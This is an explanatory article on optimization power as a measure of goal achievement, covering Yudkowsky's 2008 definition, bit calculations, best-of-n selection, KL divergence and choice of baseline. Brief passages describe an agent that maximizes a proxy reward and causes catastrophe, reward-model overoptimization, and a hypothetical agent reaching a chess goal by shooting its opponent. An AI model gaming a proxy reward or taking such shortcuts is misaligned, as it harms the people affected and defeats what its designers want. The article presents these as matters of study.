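# Optimization power as a measure of how well agents achieve goals

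## What optimization power is meant to compare

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of artificial intelligence, proposed optimization power as a measure of how well an agent achieves its goals. An agent here is anything whose behaviour pushes events toward some results rather than others, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. To apply the measure, one estimates the probability that a result at least as good as the agent's would have occurred if the agent had not been trying. Each halving of that probability adds one bit of optimization power.

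Optimization power is meant to compare agents that have different goals and work differently inside. When two agents have the same goal, it is easy to tell which is better at achieving it. If two sprinters both want to reach the line first, for example, we can time them. But a chess program and a vineyard manager have no goal in common, so nobody can rank them by a shared score. Comparing how they work inside won't help much either, because they work so differently.

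Suppose a market stall has sixteen melons. A shopper wants the heaviest one, and a robot arm runs a program that ranks melons by ripeness. Each takes one melon from the full stall. Picking a melon is the *domain*, a bounded kind of task with its own possible actions and results, and the sixteen melons are the possible *outcomes*. The shopper's ranking from lightest to heaviest is a *preference ordering*, which puts the outcomes in order but doesn't show how much better one is than the next. A *utility function* adds this information by giving each outcome a number, so the step from the third-best melon to the second can be worth ten times the step from second to first. The measure also needs a *baseline*, the probability distribution over outcomes that one assumes when the agent is not optimizing. A natural choice for melons is a blind grab, which gives each melon a one in sixteen chance.

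Suppose the shopper leaves with the second-heaviest melon and the arm with the ripest. A melon picked at random would be at least as heavy as the shopper's two times in sixteen, and at least as ripe as the arm's one time in sixteen. So the arm did better by its own criterion than the shopper did by hers, 4 bits against 3. This comparison doesn't require a common scale for weight and ripeness, or any examination of the shopper's brain or the arm's software.

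### The posts of 2008

Yudkowsky developed the idea in a series of blog posts that autumn. He wrote the first, *Optimization* (2008), in September because he expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence" and wanted to explain the more basic notion first. His main example is a Toyota Corolla. A Corolla has roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms, and only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways to arrange that many atoms would count as a car. Someone who drew one random arrangement every Planck interval (roughly the shortest meaningful time in physics) would wait many ages of the universe to get even a wagon with wheels, let alone one with an engine.

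The point also holds among things that are already nearly Corollas. If someone reassembled the parts of the air conditioner in thousands of different ways, almost every result would still be recognizably a car, but a worse one, because the air conditioning would no longer work. Arrangements that a human driver would rank at least as high as the real Corolla are a very small fraction of a very large number of possibilities, and the designers found one. Yudkowsky made a similar comparison for planning, between the number of legal chess moves and the number of winning ones.

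The Corolla does not have to be a particularly good car to count as optimized. Some designs made from the same atoms would be faster, safer and more economical, so Yudkowsky calls it optimized but not optimal. Even a wooden wagon counts as optimized, because cutting boards into random shapes and nailing them together at random would almost certainly not produce one.

Optimization does not require a mind. Natural selection has no intentions, but it counts as an optimization process because it hits small targets. Yudkowsky reports that popular audiences tend to hear an echo of creationism in the idea of small targets. Creationists argue that shaking a box of atoms will not produce a rabbit. He agrees, but their argument leaves out natural selection, which keeps the chance changes that work and over billions of years does produce rabbits. A commenter also pointed out that how good a car someone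 can build depends heavily on the society around the builder. Yudkowsky replied that this was why he wrote of "optimization processes" and not just optimizers: a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew. The reply is reasonable, but anyone applying the measure still has to decide how much to credit to the optimizer and how much to its surroundings, since bits credited to "the designer of the Corolla" may be the result of a century of engineering.

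The follow-up in October, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), reduced the requirements to the agent's preference ordering and a way to measure how much of the space of outcomes a set of outcomes takes up. Yudkowsky also interpreted the number as how surprised an observer would be by the result, assuming there was no optimization. The baseline represents that assumption. This interpretation explains why a highly optimized object is evidence that something optimized it.

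Yudkowsky distinguishes raw optimization power from intelligence, which *Measuring Optimization Power* defines in its last line as efficient cross-domain optimization. He discussed that definition in a post of that name the next day. The economist Robin Hanson asked what would then separate intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people reach goals that looked unlikely beforehand. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very well in chess but is useless in every other domain. Yudkowsky still thought the raw figure worth having by itself, partly because a powerful enough process can do great harm or good whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

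### What a good definition should do

At the end of October, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky listed the criteria that his own definition of intelligence was supposed to meet. He was disagreeing with Hanson, who thought the right tool was a production function, the economist's formula for how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. Yudkowsky invited economists to show how that would work. Most of his criteria also bear directly on optimization power, the measure underlying his definition.

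A definition should separate function from form. Yudkowsky argues that the Turing Test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human, fails to do this. He compares it to observing that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true but doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane. He also objected to a suggestion he once heard from a senior AI researcher, to rate systems by memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, because these are resources a system uses. Optimization power separates function from form well because only the outcome enters the calculation.

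He also wanted a quantity rather than a label of "intelligent" or "not intelligent". An engineer who can calculate lift can work out how far a design is from flying, while one who knows only that flight means leaving the ground can't.

The definition of optimization power should not be parochial to humans, so IQ tests are unsuitable even though they give numbers. Yudkowsky compares using them to the Wright brothers relying on a "Fly-Q" test, with norms taken from the average pigeon and points for wingspan. *Measuring Optimization Power* raises a less obvious version of the same worry. People tend to give no credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even one that a chimpanzee or a snail would have great trouble finding. In effect, they include a human level of competence in the baseline. A program that finds only obvious solutions then seems to have achieved nothing, though it may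 have achieved a lot compared with random choice.

The measure takes the form it does mainly because it is meant to work across different utility functions. Average utility can't be compared between agents, because the numbers in a utility function have no fixed zero or unit. Adding 3 to all of them, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so an average of 40 for one agent and 90 for another doesn't show which did better. A score that depends only on the preference ordering is unaffected by these operations, though it also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky also wanted to be able to recognize intelligence by watching a system, without first assuming that it has a particular utility function. He thought production functions would have trouble mainly with these two requirements, because economists can infer valuations from market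 prices, but prices presuppose that somebody has already done the valuing.

Yudkowsky also did not want a definition that confined intelligence to a narrow problem such as chess, because it would miss creative shortcuts. Outside the game, he writes, no rule of nature stops a player from snatching the opponent's queen off the board or shooting the opponent. An agent that thinks of this has found a route to its goal that a test of chess skill would not register.

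Finally, he added something closer to a sanity check. The measure should give a very high score to an entity that can build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star that captures its energy, but not to one that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

Yudkowsky wrote that it would be nice if an operational test could measure intelligence, but he gave up this property because he saw a strong conflict between it and the demands about shortcuts and differing utility functions. The conflict arises because a test needs a fixed list of permitted actions and a fixed standard of success. Counting outcomes in chess is at least conceivable because the rules exclude everything that isn't chess. If shooting the opponent is allowed, no one can list the possible outcomes, let alone say how probable each would have been by default. Yudkowsky had already conceded in *Optimization*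 that exact measurement is impossible outside small, formal domains.

He did not regard this as fatal. He argued that nobody can carry out exact Bayesian updating (revising the probability of every hypothesis after each new observation) on a real problem, yet it is still a useful standard for judging the approximations that people do use. The analogy seems fair, but an ideal is more useful when someone can compute it in at least some cases, and in 2008 there were few such cases. A commenter under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* complained that without a single precise example he couldn't tell what the measure was. Small cases like the melon stall are not hard to construct, but they all work by closing the domain, which excludes creative shortcuts, so anyone who wants an actual number has to accept some of that loss.

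### Other uses of the phrase

Many readers will have met "optimization power" in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means something else. Bostrom uses it to discuss how fast a machine of roughly human ability might become far more capable, and he writes:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power here is the design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, also describes optimization power as effort applied to the problem. Most of this effort comes from programmers and engineers at first, and from the system itself after a point Bostrom calls the crossover.

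Bostrom's quantity is thus an input, whereas Yudkowsky's describes a result, so the two can differ widely. The reading-group guide finds surprisingly little relation between public research funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply in the OECD countries around 1980, and several indicators of technical progress. That is one case, chosen for convenience and not examined closely, but it shows how a large effort could meet high recalcitrance and achieve an outcome that was likely anyway, which would give Bostrom's term a high value and Yudkowsky's a low one.

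Bostrom's usage also lacks a unit. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), a blog post from the same year as the book, criticizes him for never defining the term and only relating it to other equally vague terms. This is a little harsh, since "quality-weighted design effort" is a loose definition. But Bostrom concedes that the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to quantify its inputs.

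Work on machine learning often uses a related phrase, "optimization pressure", for how hard a procedure pushes toward a target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes this explicit with a parameter $\lambda$. Its agent pursues a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what its designers want, and $\lambda$ controls how far the agent may move from a starting distribution over policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. If $\lambda$ is low enough, some proxy yields better results than the present state of affairs. But a sufficiently capable agent that simply maximizes the proxy causes catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits. Those bits measure information about the designers' wishes and are unrelated to bits of optimization power.

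*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) comes closer to Yudkowsky's wording, with an "optimizing power" $k$. At $k = 0$, the starting distribution over states of the world is unchanged, and as $k$ grows without limit, probability concentrates on the states the agent values most. The starting distribution serves much like a baseline. But $k$ is a parameter that the theorist sets, and the definition deliberately allows more than one way of concentrating probability, so two optimizers with the same $k$ need not achieve equally improbable results.

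A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished power from effort, or pressure, by what one has to know to assess each. Power can be observed in the world without knowing how the agent searches, whereas effort depends on how many steps the particular searcher takes and the resources each step uses. A robot arm that scans all sixteen melons before taking the ripest exerts the same power as one that spots it at a glance, but with a very different amount of effort.

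## How the bits are calculated

To score an outcome, rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best by the agent's own preferences. Then add up the baseline probability of every outcome at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and take the negative base-2 logarithm of the total. If $p(y)$ is the baseline probability of outcome $y$, and $y \succeq x$ means that the agent ranks $y$ at least as high as $x$, the optimization power of outcome $x$ is

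$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \,\succeq\, x} p(y)$$

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky counts outcomes when there are finitely many, which treats them all as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 blog post, uses the baseline probability even for a finite list, so the score always reflects how likely a result this good was by default. Choosing the baseline is a separate problem, and the examples below mostly assume equal probabilities.

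If an agent achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes with no ties, two of the eight are at least as good as the outcome achieved, counting that outcome itself. The probability of an outcome at least this good is therefore 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, which is the *ceiling*, the highest score this domain allows. The third best scores 1.42 bits and the fourth best scores 1. The worst scores 0, the lowest possible score, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

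An outcome that the baseline would match or beat one time in a million scores $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or 19.9 bits. A one-in-a-trillion outcome scores 39.9 bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable but makes large differences look small, since 10 extra bits mean the baseline is about a thousand times less likely to do as well.

### Actions with uncertain results

The formula scores an outcome, but what an agent chooses is an action, and the same action can turn out in different ways. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore defines the optimization power of an action as an expected value. If action $a$ leads to outcome $x$ with probability $p_a(x)$, then

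$$\mathrm{OP}(a) = \sum_x p_a(x)\,\mathrm{OP}(x)$$

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* reached the same idea by imagining a machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states. The machine always leaves the puzzle in the best state (3 bits) or the second best (2 bits), but nobody knows how often it reaches each. If three runs score 2, 2 and 3 bits, the average is 2.33 bits. But the machine might reach the best state 9,999 times in 10,000 and have been very unlucky in two of these runs, so a single outcome's score can be a poor guide to what the machine usually does.

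Averaging the bits assumes that every bit is equally valuable, an assumption the original measure didn't make. An action certain to get the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits. One with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst scores 2.1, so it ranks higher even if the agent would hate to take that gamble. A preference ordering over outcomes doesn't determine which gamble the agent prefers. For plans, Yudkowsky suggested measuring how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans, which requires a utility function.

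### What a random choice scores

An agent that chooses at random scores above zero on average. With eight untied outcomes, a random pick is equally likely to score 3, 2, 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 or 0 bits, which average 1.09. A random pick from the stall of sixteen melons averages 1.23 bits. The average rises with the number of outcomes toward $1/\ln 2$, about 1.44 bits.

A random pick averages more than 0 bits because scores can't be negative. A pick in the worst half gets between 0 and 1 bit, while one in the best thousandth gets about 10 or more. Ties lower the average. If the agent only cares whether a coin lands heads, a random flip scores 1 bit for heads and 0 for tails, which averages half a bit.

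A score of 1 or 2 bits from a single trial is very weak evidence of skill. The next question is how well an agent would do if its only skill were trying many times and keeping the best result.

Suppose it draws $k$ outcomes at random from a very large space and keeps the one it ranks highest. It helps to measure scores in natural logarithms for a moment. The probability that one random draw scores more than $t$ is then $e^{-t}$, which is also the standard formula for the lifetime of a component that is equally likely to fail at any moment, however old it is. The best of $k$ draws corresponds to the last survivor among $k$ light bulbs of this kind, each with an average life of 1. While all $k$ are burning, the average wait for a failure is $1/k$. The next failure takes another $1/(k-1)$ on average, and so on until a single bulb remains, which lasts 1 more unit. The total is the harmonic number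 $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits:

$$\text{expected score of the best of } k = \frac{H_k}{\ln 2}$$

The formula gives 1.44 bits for a single random draw ($k = 1$) and 10.8 bits for $k = 1{,}000$. For large $k$ it is very close to $\log_2 k + 0.83$, so each further bit requires twice as many draws. A random searcher needs about 560,000 draws to average 19.9 bits, the score of a one-in-a-million result.

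The formula holds only when the number of possible outcomes is much larger than the number of draws. With eight outcomes, the best of 1,000 draws is almost certainly the top one, which scores 3 bits rather than the 10.8 the formula gives.

### Best-of-n selection and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Language-model developers use the same procedure under the name best-of-$n$. They draw $n$ answers to a prompt, score each with a reward model (a program trained to predict which answers people prefer), and keep the highest-scoring one. To say how much optimization this applies, researchers usually report a Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If $p$ is the model's original distribution over answers and $q$ is the distribution after selection, it is

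$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The ratio inside the logarithm measures how many times more likely selection makes each answer. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives this ratio for a continuous space as $n v^{n-1}$, where $v$ is the share of the original answers that the chosen one beats. Its logarithm is $\ln n + (n-1)\ln v$. Since $v$ is the largest of $n$ random fractions, $\ln v$ averages $-1/n$, so the divergence, which is the average of the whole logarithm, is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. For $n = 1{,}000$ that is 5.9 natural units (nats), or 8.5 bits.

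| Number of tries | Expected optimization power (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.23 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 7.48 | 5.22 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 16.71 | 14.43 |

The two columns describe the same procedure, but they differ by about 2.3 bits when $n$ is large. Most of the gap comes from the scales having different zero points. When $n = 1$ there is no selection, so the distribution is unchanged and the divergence is zero, but a random draw still averages 1.44 bits of optimization power.

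A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a version of the score that removes this difference. It is an action's expected score minus the average score that the action's results would get if their own distribution were the baseline. A random choice then gets zero, while an action that is sure to achieve the second best of eight still gets 2 bits. The best of 1,000 gets 9.4 bits, which is still higher than 8.5.

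The remaining difference comes from how each measure treats a lucky draw. Selecting the best of 1,000 draws can make an answer at most 1,000 times more likely, so no single answer can contribute more than $\log_2 1{,}000$, about 10 bits, to the average that makes up the divergence. Optimization power has no such limit, so if one of the thousand draws is a one-in-a-billion answer, the score is about 30 bits.

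The measures can disagree much more than this, because KL divergence ignores which outcomes the agent prefers. If the robot arm at the melon stall always takes the least ripe melon, the divergence of its behaviour from a blind grab is 4 bits, the same as if it always took the ripest. But by the arm's own ranking, its optimization power is 0 bits when it always takes the least ripe melon and 4 bits when it always takes the ripest.

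Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a related problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Working with GPT-3 models, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimized harder against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-$n$, they fitted the change in gold score with the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. They chose this form based on results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$.

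But when Gao and colleagues optimized by reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights step by step, it used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ did for a similar effect. They concluded that KL divergence works well for tracking a single method but shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. This seriously limits it as a substitute for optimization power, which is meant to compare optimizers that work differently. KL divergence is still the usual measure within a single framework. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures optimization effort as a divergence budget $K$ and finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of $K$ and the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used to build the proxy.

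### Corrections to the best-of-n formula

Gao and colleagues used $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact divergence, as did much of the literature at the time. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, which doubles its probability, however many samples there are. The true divergence therefore never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula gives 8.5 bits at $n = 1{,}000$ and keeps growing with $n$.

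The formula is accurate when each possible answer is so improbable that the $n$ samples are unlikely to include the same one twice. Long free text often meets this condition, but short factual answers may not. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula to be a loose upper bound at around 20 samples. Because the formula can overestimate the true divergence but never underestimate it, earlier papers that plotted reward against it made best-of-$n$ look somewhat worse than it is.

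The harmonic formula for optimization power needs the same correction. When single outcomes have high probability, $H_k/\ln 2$ is an upper bound on the expected score, because the score counts the full probability of every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, including that outcome itself. In a small space, the two measures agree after enough tries. With eight equally likely outcomes, for example, selection then always finds the best one, and both measures give 3 bits.

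Other papers have since extended the bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same expression using exponential variables, as in the light bulb example above. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that Beirami's version assumes a finite set of answers with no two rewards equal, and also bounds the divergence of "soft" best-of-$n$, which picks among the samples at random but favours those with higher rewards. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) tightens the result for the soft version without assuming that rewards have a maximum. It also provides an estimate, computable from samples, that on average exceeds the divergence reached with unlimited samples by less than 1 bit ($\ln 2$ nats).

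Beirami and colleagues analyze a procedure that is useful for measuring optimization power itself, in which answers are drawn until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a random answer reaches the threshold with probability $w$, the divergence is $\ln(1/w)$, which is Yudkowsky's score, in nats, for an outcome exactly at the threshold. They also show that if the procedure stops at draw number $M$, the harmonic number $H_{M-1}$ equals $\ln(1/w)$ on average.

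Anyone who can sample from the baseline can therefore estimate an agent's score without listing the outcomes. They draw until a result matches or beats the agent's. If this takes $M$ draws, the estimate is $H_{M-1}/\ln 2$ bits, or 2.6 bits for four draws. A single estimate is noisy, so averaging several gives a better one. The method is practical for modest scores, but a one-in-a-million result takes a million draws on average for each estimate.

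### Adding scores across problems

Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add. If the puzzle-solving machine reaches the best of eight states on each of two separate puzzles, a random process would match it on both one time in 64, and the two scores of 3 bits add up to 6 bits. One can therefore score a large task by splitting it into independent parts and adding their scores.

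The commenter who proposed the machine found it strange that solving a second puzzle doubles the machine's total without making the machine more powerful. The commenter suggested treating the total as the amount of optimization the machine has exerted, and the expected score per puzzle as its power. This way of recording scores seems right to me only if writers state each time which figure they are quoting.

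Another condition for exact addition is that a pair of results counts as at least as good as the agent's only if it is at least as good on each part separately. Suppose the machine gets the second-best state on both puzzles, for 2 bits each. Of the 64 possible pairs, 4 are at least as good on both puzzles, which gives the expected 4 bits. But if the machine's owner judges a pair by adding the two places, a first and a third are as good as two seconds. Two more pairs then count, which makes 6 of the 64, and the score falls to 3.4 bits.

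Summing bits across tasks also sums the bits that come from luck. An agent that chooses at random on 100 puzzles, each with eight outcomes, will collect about 109 bits in total. Another random run would have only about one chance in $2^{109}$ of doing at least as well on every puzzle, but matching nearly any random run would be similarly unlikely. If one instead ranks complete sets of 100 results from worst to best and scores the whole set once, a random run averages at most 1.44 bits. A summed score therefore needs to be compared with the sum that chance would produce.

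### The entropy reading

Yudkowsky also describes the calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* as a kind of entropy. In information theory, entropy measures uncertainty about which state a system is in. Eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits of entropy. Learning only that the outcome is one of the best two leaves 1 bit, and the reduction of 2 bits equals the score for the second-best outcome. Yudkowsky calls this quantity negentropy, or negative entropy, relative to a preference ordering.

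Yudkowsky's example is a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows which way it is set, so forcing it into the position that saves the world removes one bit of uncertainty about it. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so at least one bit has to go somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat radiated into space. Unlike the switch, the photon doesn't matter to anyone. Yudkowsky thinks that much of life consists of moving entropy out of the things one cares about and into things one doesn't. He argues that if preferences did not separate the two, the second law would make optimization impossible.

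The comparison helps explain how things can keep getting better by some agent's standards while physical entropy rises, but it doesn't show that optimization power is a physical quantity. Forcing the switch the other way would remove just as much uncertainty and produce just as much waste heat, but it would score 0 bits instead of 1 for someone who wants the world saved. The difference in score comes only from that person's preference ordering.

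### Whether a high score is evidence of an optimizer

Yudkowsky claims that the score "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimization process. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work, and optimization power is the negative logarithm of such a probability. But Bayesian updating requires a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the actual result if there is an optimizer with its probability if there isn't.

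The commenter's example shows how much these can differ. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe a result of 10 bits. That result rules out an optimizer, even though a result this good would occur by chance only one time in 1,024.

The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on what we have observed. If we learn only that the score was *at least* 10 bits, the tail probability is the right probability of that result by chance. An optimizer that always reaches 100 bits was certain to score at least 10, so the evidence favours it over chance by 1,024 to 1. If we learn that the score was exactly 10 bits, the conclusion reverses, because that optimizer would have scored 100.

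The commenter allowed that Yudkowsky's claim might work if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits. In that case, the claim seems to nearly hold. In a large outcome space, chance produces a score between 10 and 11 bits one time in 2,048. An optimizer equally likely to land in any one-bit band from 0 to 100 produces such a score one time in 100. The result then favours an optimizer by about 20 to 1, far less than 1,024 to 1. For a score between 20 and 21 bits, the same calculation gives about 21,000 to 1. The ratio doubles with every bit, while not knowing the optimizer's strength always reduces it by a factor of about 50. So on this assumption, very high scores are strong evidence of an optimizer. More generally, they are strong evidence unless an optimizer would have been extremely unlikely to stop at the score observed.

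This calculation assumes that the preference ordering is known before the outcome is observed. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin flipped 30 times, producing a random-looking string. An agent that wanted exactly that string would score 30 bits, but one could say the same of whatever string came up. He answers that a hypothesis about an agent should shorten the total description of events, even after counting the bits needed to state what the agent wants and how powerful it is. Specifying an arbitrary string of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, so supposing that an agent wanted that string doesn't make the description any shorter.

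## Choosing the baseline and the outcome space

*Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki page on the mathematics of orderings, explains that a preference ordering is enough to tell whether a system is moving toward better states, but that comparing how strongly two systems optimize typically also requires a probability measure or a utility function. Optimization power uses a probability measure, called the baseline. The score could be almost anything until someone decides which outcomes were possible and how likely each one was.

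One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an extreme example. Suppose the list has one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a million in which they break in different ways. If all outcomes count equally, an agent that wants the laws to hold scores 19.9 bits for something that was going to happen anyway.

The list of possible outcomes may also have no natural end. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that someone looking for the shortest program that does a task is searching among all possible programs. If the task is to compress the human genome, it probably makes no difference whether the search covers programs of up to 1 gigabyte or up to 10. But if every string of bits counts as a possible program, the larger limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same solution.

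### Four baselines

Suppose a room has ten toys on the floor and a robot gets ten moves. On each move the robot names one toy, which goes into the box unless it is already there. The robot puts all ten away, and its owner cares only whether the room is tidy.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Score for the tidy room |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | How rare are results this good among all the listed ones? | 10 bits |
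| Doing nothing | How likely was this result without the agent? | 11 bits |
| Random actions | How likely was a blind choice among the same moves to do as well? | 11.4 bits |
| Random programs | How likely was a randomly written rule to do as well? | at most 8 bits |

If each of ten toys is either in the box or on the floor, there are 1,024 possible arrangements, and only one is tidy. Counting them equally requires only a list of the arrangements, so this baseline doesn't account for how rooms usually end up.

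The score against the do-nothing baseline uses a figure from a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, where a similar room had one chance in 2,048 of ending up tidy without the robot. If a parent tidied the room on half of all evenings, this score would fall to 1 bit for the same moves. The other three scores wouldn't change, because they don't depend on who else is in the house.

A baseline of random actions includes all 10 billion possible sequences of ten moves, of which 3,628,800 name every toy once. *A universal score for optimizers* (2018), a blog post, uses this baseline and describes it as a competition against a bot that acts at random. Its author wanted to be able to say that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play, is better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess.

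A random program is written by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. The figure of 8 bits in the table is based on the assumption that an 8-bit program in some simple robot language can work through the toys in order. That program alone has a probability of 1/256, so the baseline must tidy the room at least that often.

Writers do not always distinguish these baselines. Yudkowsky's original post uses a random selection from the space of outcomes, while a short summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) measures how improbable the goal would be without the process. For the robot in a house with a tidy parent, the first baseline gives 10 bits and the second gives 1 bit.

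A baseline of doing nothing can give odd results when someone else is ready to step in, though it seems the most natural choice for judging an agent's effect on the world. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* discusses a player who could have let a stronger player, Shin, take over. If Shin would have won 19 times in 20, the first player's own win scores only 0.07 bits, however well they played. A commenter there defends this kind of result, arguing that if the player only wanted their side to win, not letting Shin play was a mistake. If they wanted to win by themselves, they were optimizing for a different goal and should get a different score. The commenter adds that this defence requires the goals to be simple, because any behaviour can be described as perfect pursuit of exactly that behaviour.

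Comparing the agent with doing nothing is a special case of comparing it with a reference agent. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) defines the measure using a reference agent that may, but need not, always take a "null action". Running the reference agent in the same environment gives a different probability distribution over states at each moment, so one must also choose when to compare outcomes. For example, the robot's room may be tidy at six o'clock but covered in toys again by breakfast.

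Using a different reference agent changes what the score measures. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for a learning system that can hand any decision to a human. The proposal's reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always hands over. The paper also distinguishes two uses of the inaction baseline. Research on side effects uses it to penalize an agent for any departure, good or bad, from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, while a performance measure uses it to give credit for good departures.

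### Merging and splitting actions

A commenter on *A universal score for optimizers* objected that its score depends on how one lists the actions. If several very similar actions lead to equally good results, merging them into one changes the score.

A robot arm that takes the ripest of sixteen melons scores 4 bits if each melon counts as one action. If gripping the ripest melon from the left and from the right are listed as separate actions, two of the seventeen actions are as good as the one the arm took, and the score falls to 3.1 bits. If the ripest melon has one listed grip and each of the other fifteen has ten, the score rises to 7.2 bits. Splitting every melon's entry in two leaves the score at 4 bits because the proportions stay the same.

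The level of detail used to describe actions can matter much more than this. A reader's comment on Abram Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023), an essay on what it means to regard something as an agent, considers a child struggling to pick up an object. An adult would probably do even worse if they had to choose joint angles, muscle forces or the timing of individual nerve signals. If the random bot chooses among sixteen commands of the form "take melon number seven", it gets the ripest melon one time in sixteen. If it chooses among motor currents instead, it will hardly ever lift a melon at all, so the arm's score for the same melon becomes very large.

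The problem is worst when every item on a list counts equally. The do-nothing baseline avoids it because its probabilities come from what tends to happen in the world. Splitting one outcome into two versions divides its probability between them without changing the total. A random-action baseline can also avoid the problem if its randomness comes from a specified physical process, such as noise in the arm's motors.

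### The repeated number game

*A universal score for optimizers* ends with a paradox its author could not resolve. An agent picks a whole number from 1 to 10, and its utility is the number it picks. If it picks 8, three of the ten choices are at least as good, so it scores $\log_2(10/3) = 1.74$ bits. If it plays twice and picks 8 both times, its total utility is 16. Of the 100 possible pairs, 15 add up to 16 or more, so its score rises by one bit to $\log_2(100/15) = 2.74$ bits, even though it only found a fairly good answer once and repeated it.

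The score keeps rising with more rounds. Dividing by the number of rounds, as with the puzzle-solving machine, creates the opposite problem.

| Rounds, picking 8 each time | Score (bits) | Score per round (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 8.47 | 0.85 |

The per-round score falls because the game ranks results by their sum, so a random player can make up for a 6 with a 10. In very long games, each further round adds about 0.6 bits. Although the agent does the same thing every time, longer games make it look more powerful if we use the total score and weaker if we use the average.

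Random actions have to succeed by chance in every round, whereas the agent only had to choose a rule once. A commenter therefore proposed replacing random actions with random programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The machine should be "prefix-free", meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another, so that the probabilities of all programs add up to no more than 1.

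The commenter argues that a program that always picks 9 has a fixed probability under the baseline and beats the agent however many rounds they play. If such a program is 20 bits long, the baseline does better than the agent at least one time in $2^{20}$, so the agent can never score more than 20 bits, though its score might still change with the number of rounds.

The choice of baseline fits a distinction in *Measuring Optimization Power* about how people judge a computer's achievements. Deep Blue's programmers did their optimizing once, when they built it, while the machine has to optimize each game separately. A baseline of random actions gives the machine new credit for every game, while a baseline of random programs limits its total credit to roughly the number of bits needed to write its rule.

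However, nobody can compute the repaired baseline exactly, because that would require knowing which programs ever finish. The score also depends on the programming language. If a translator from one language to another takes 200 bits, switching languages may change a score by up to 200 bits, which is far more than most of the scores discussed so far. Hibbard (2008) showed that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence can't be unbiased unless one restricts the choice of universal machine. His result concerns weights on environments rather than on agents' programs, but the choice of language affects both in much the same way.

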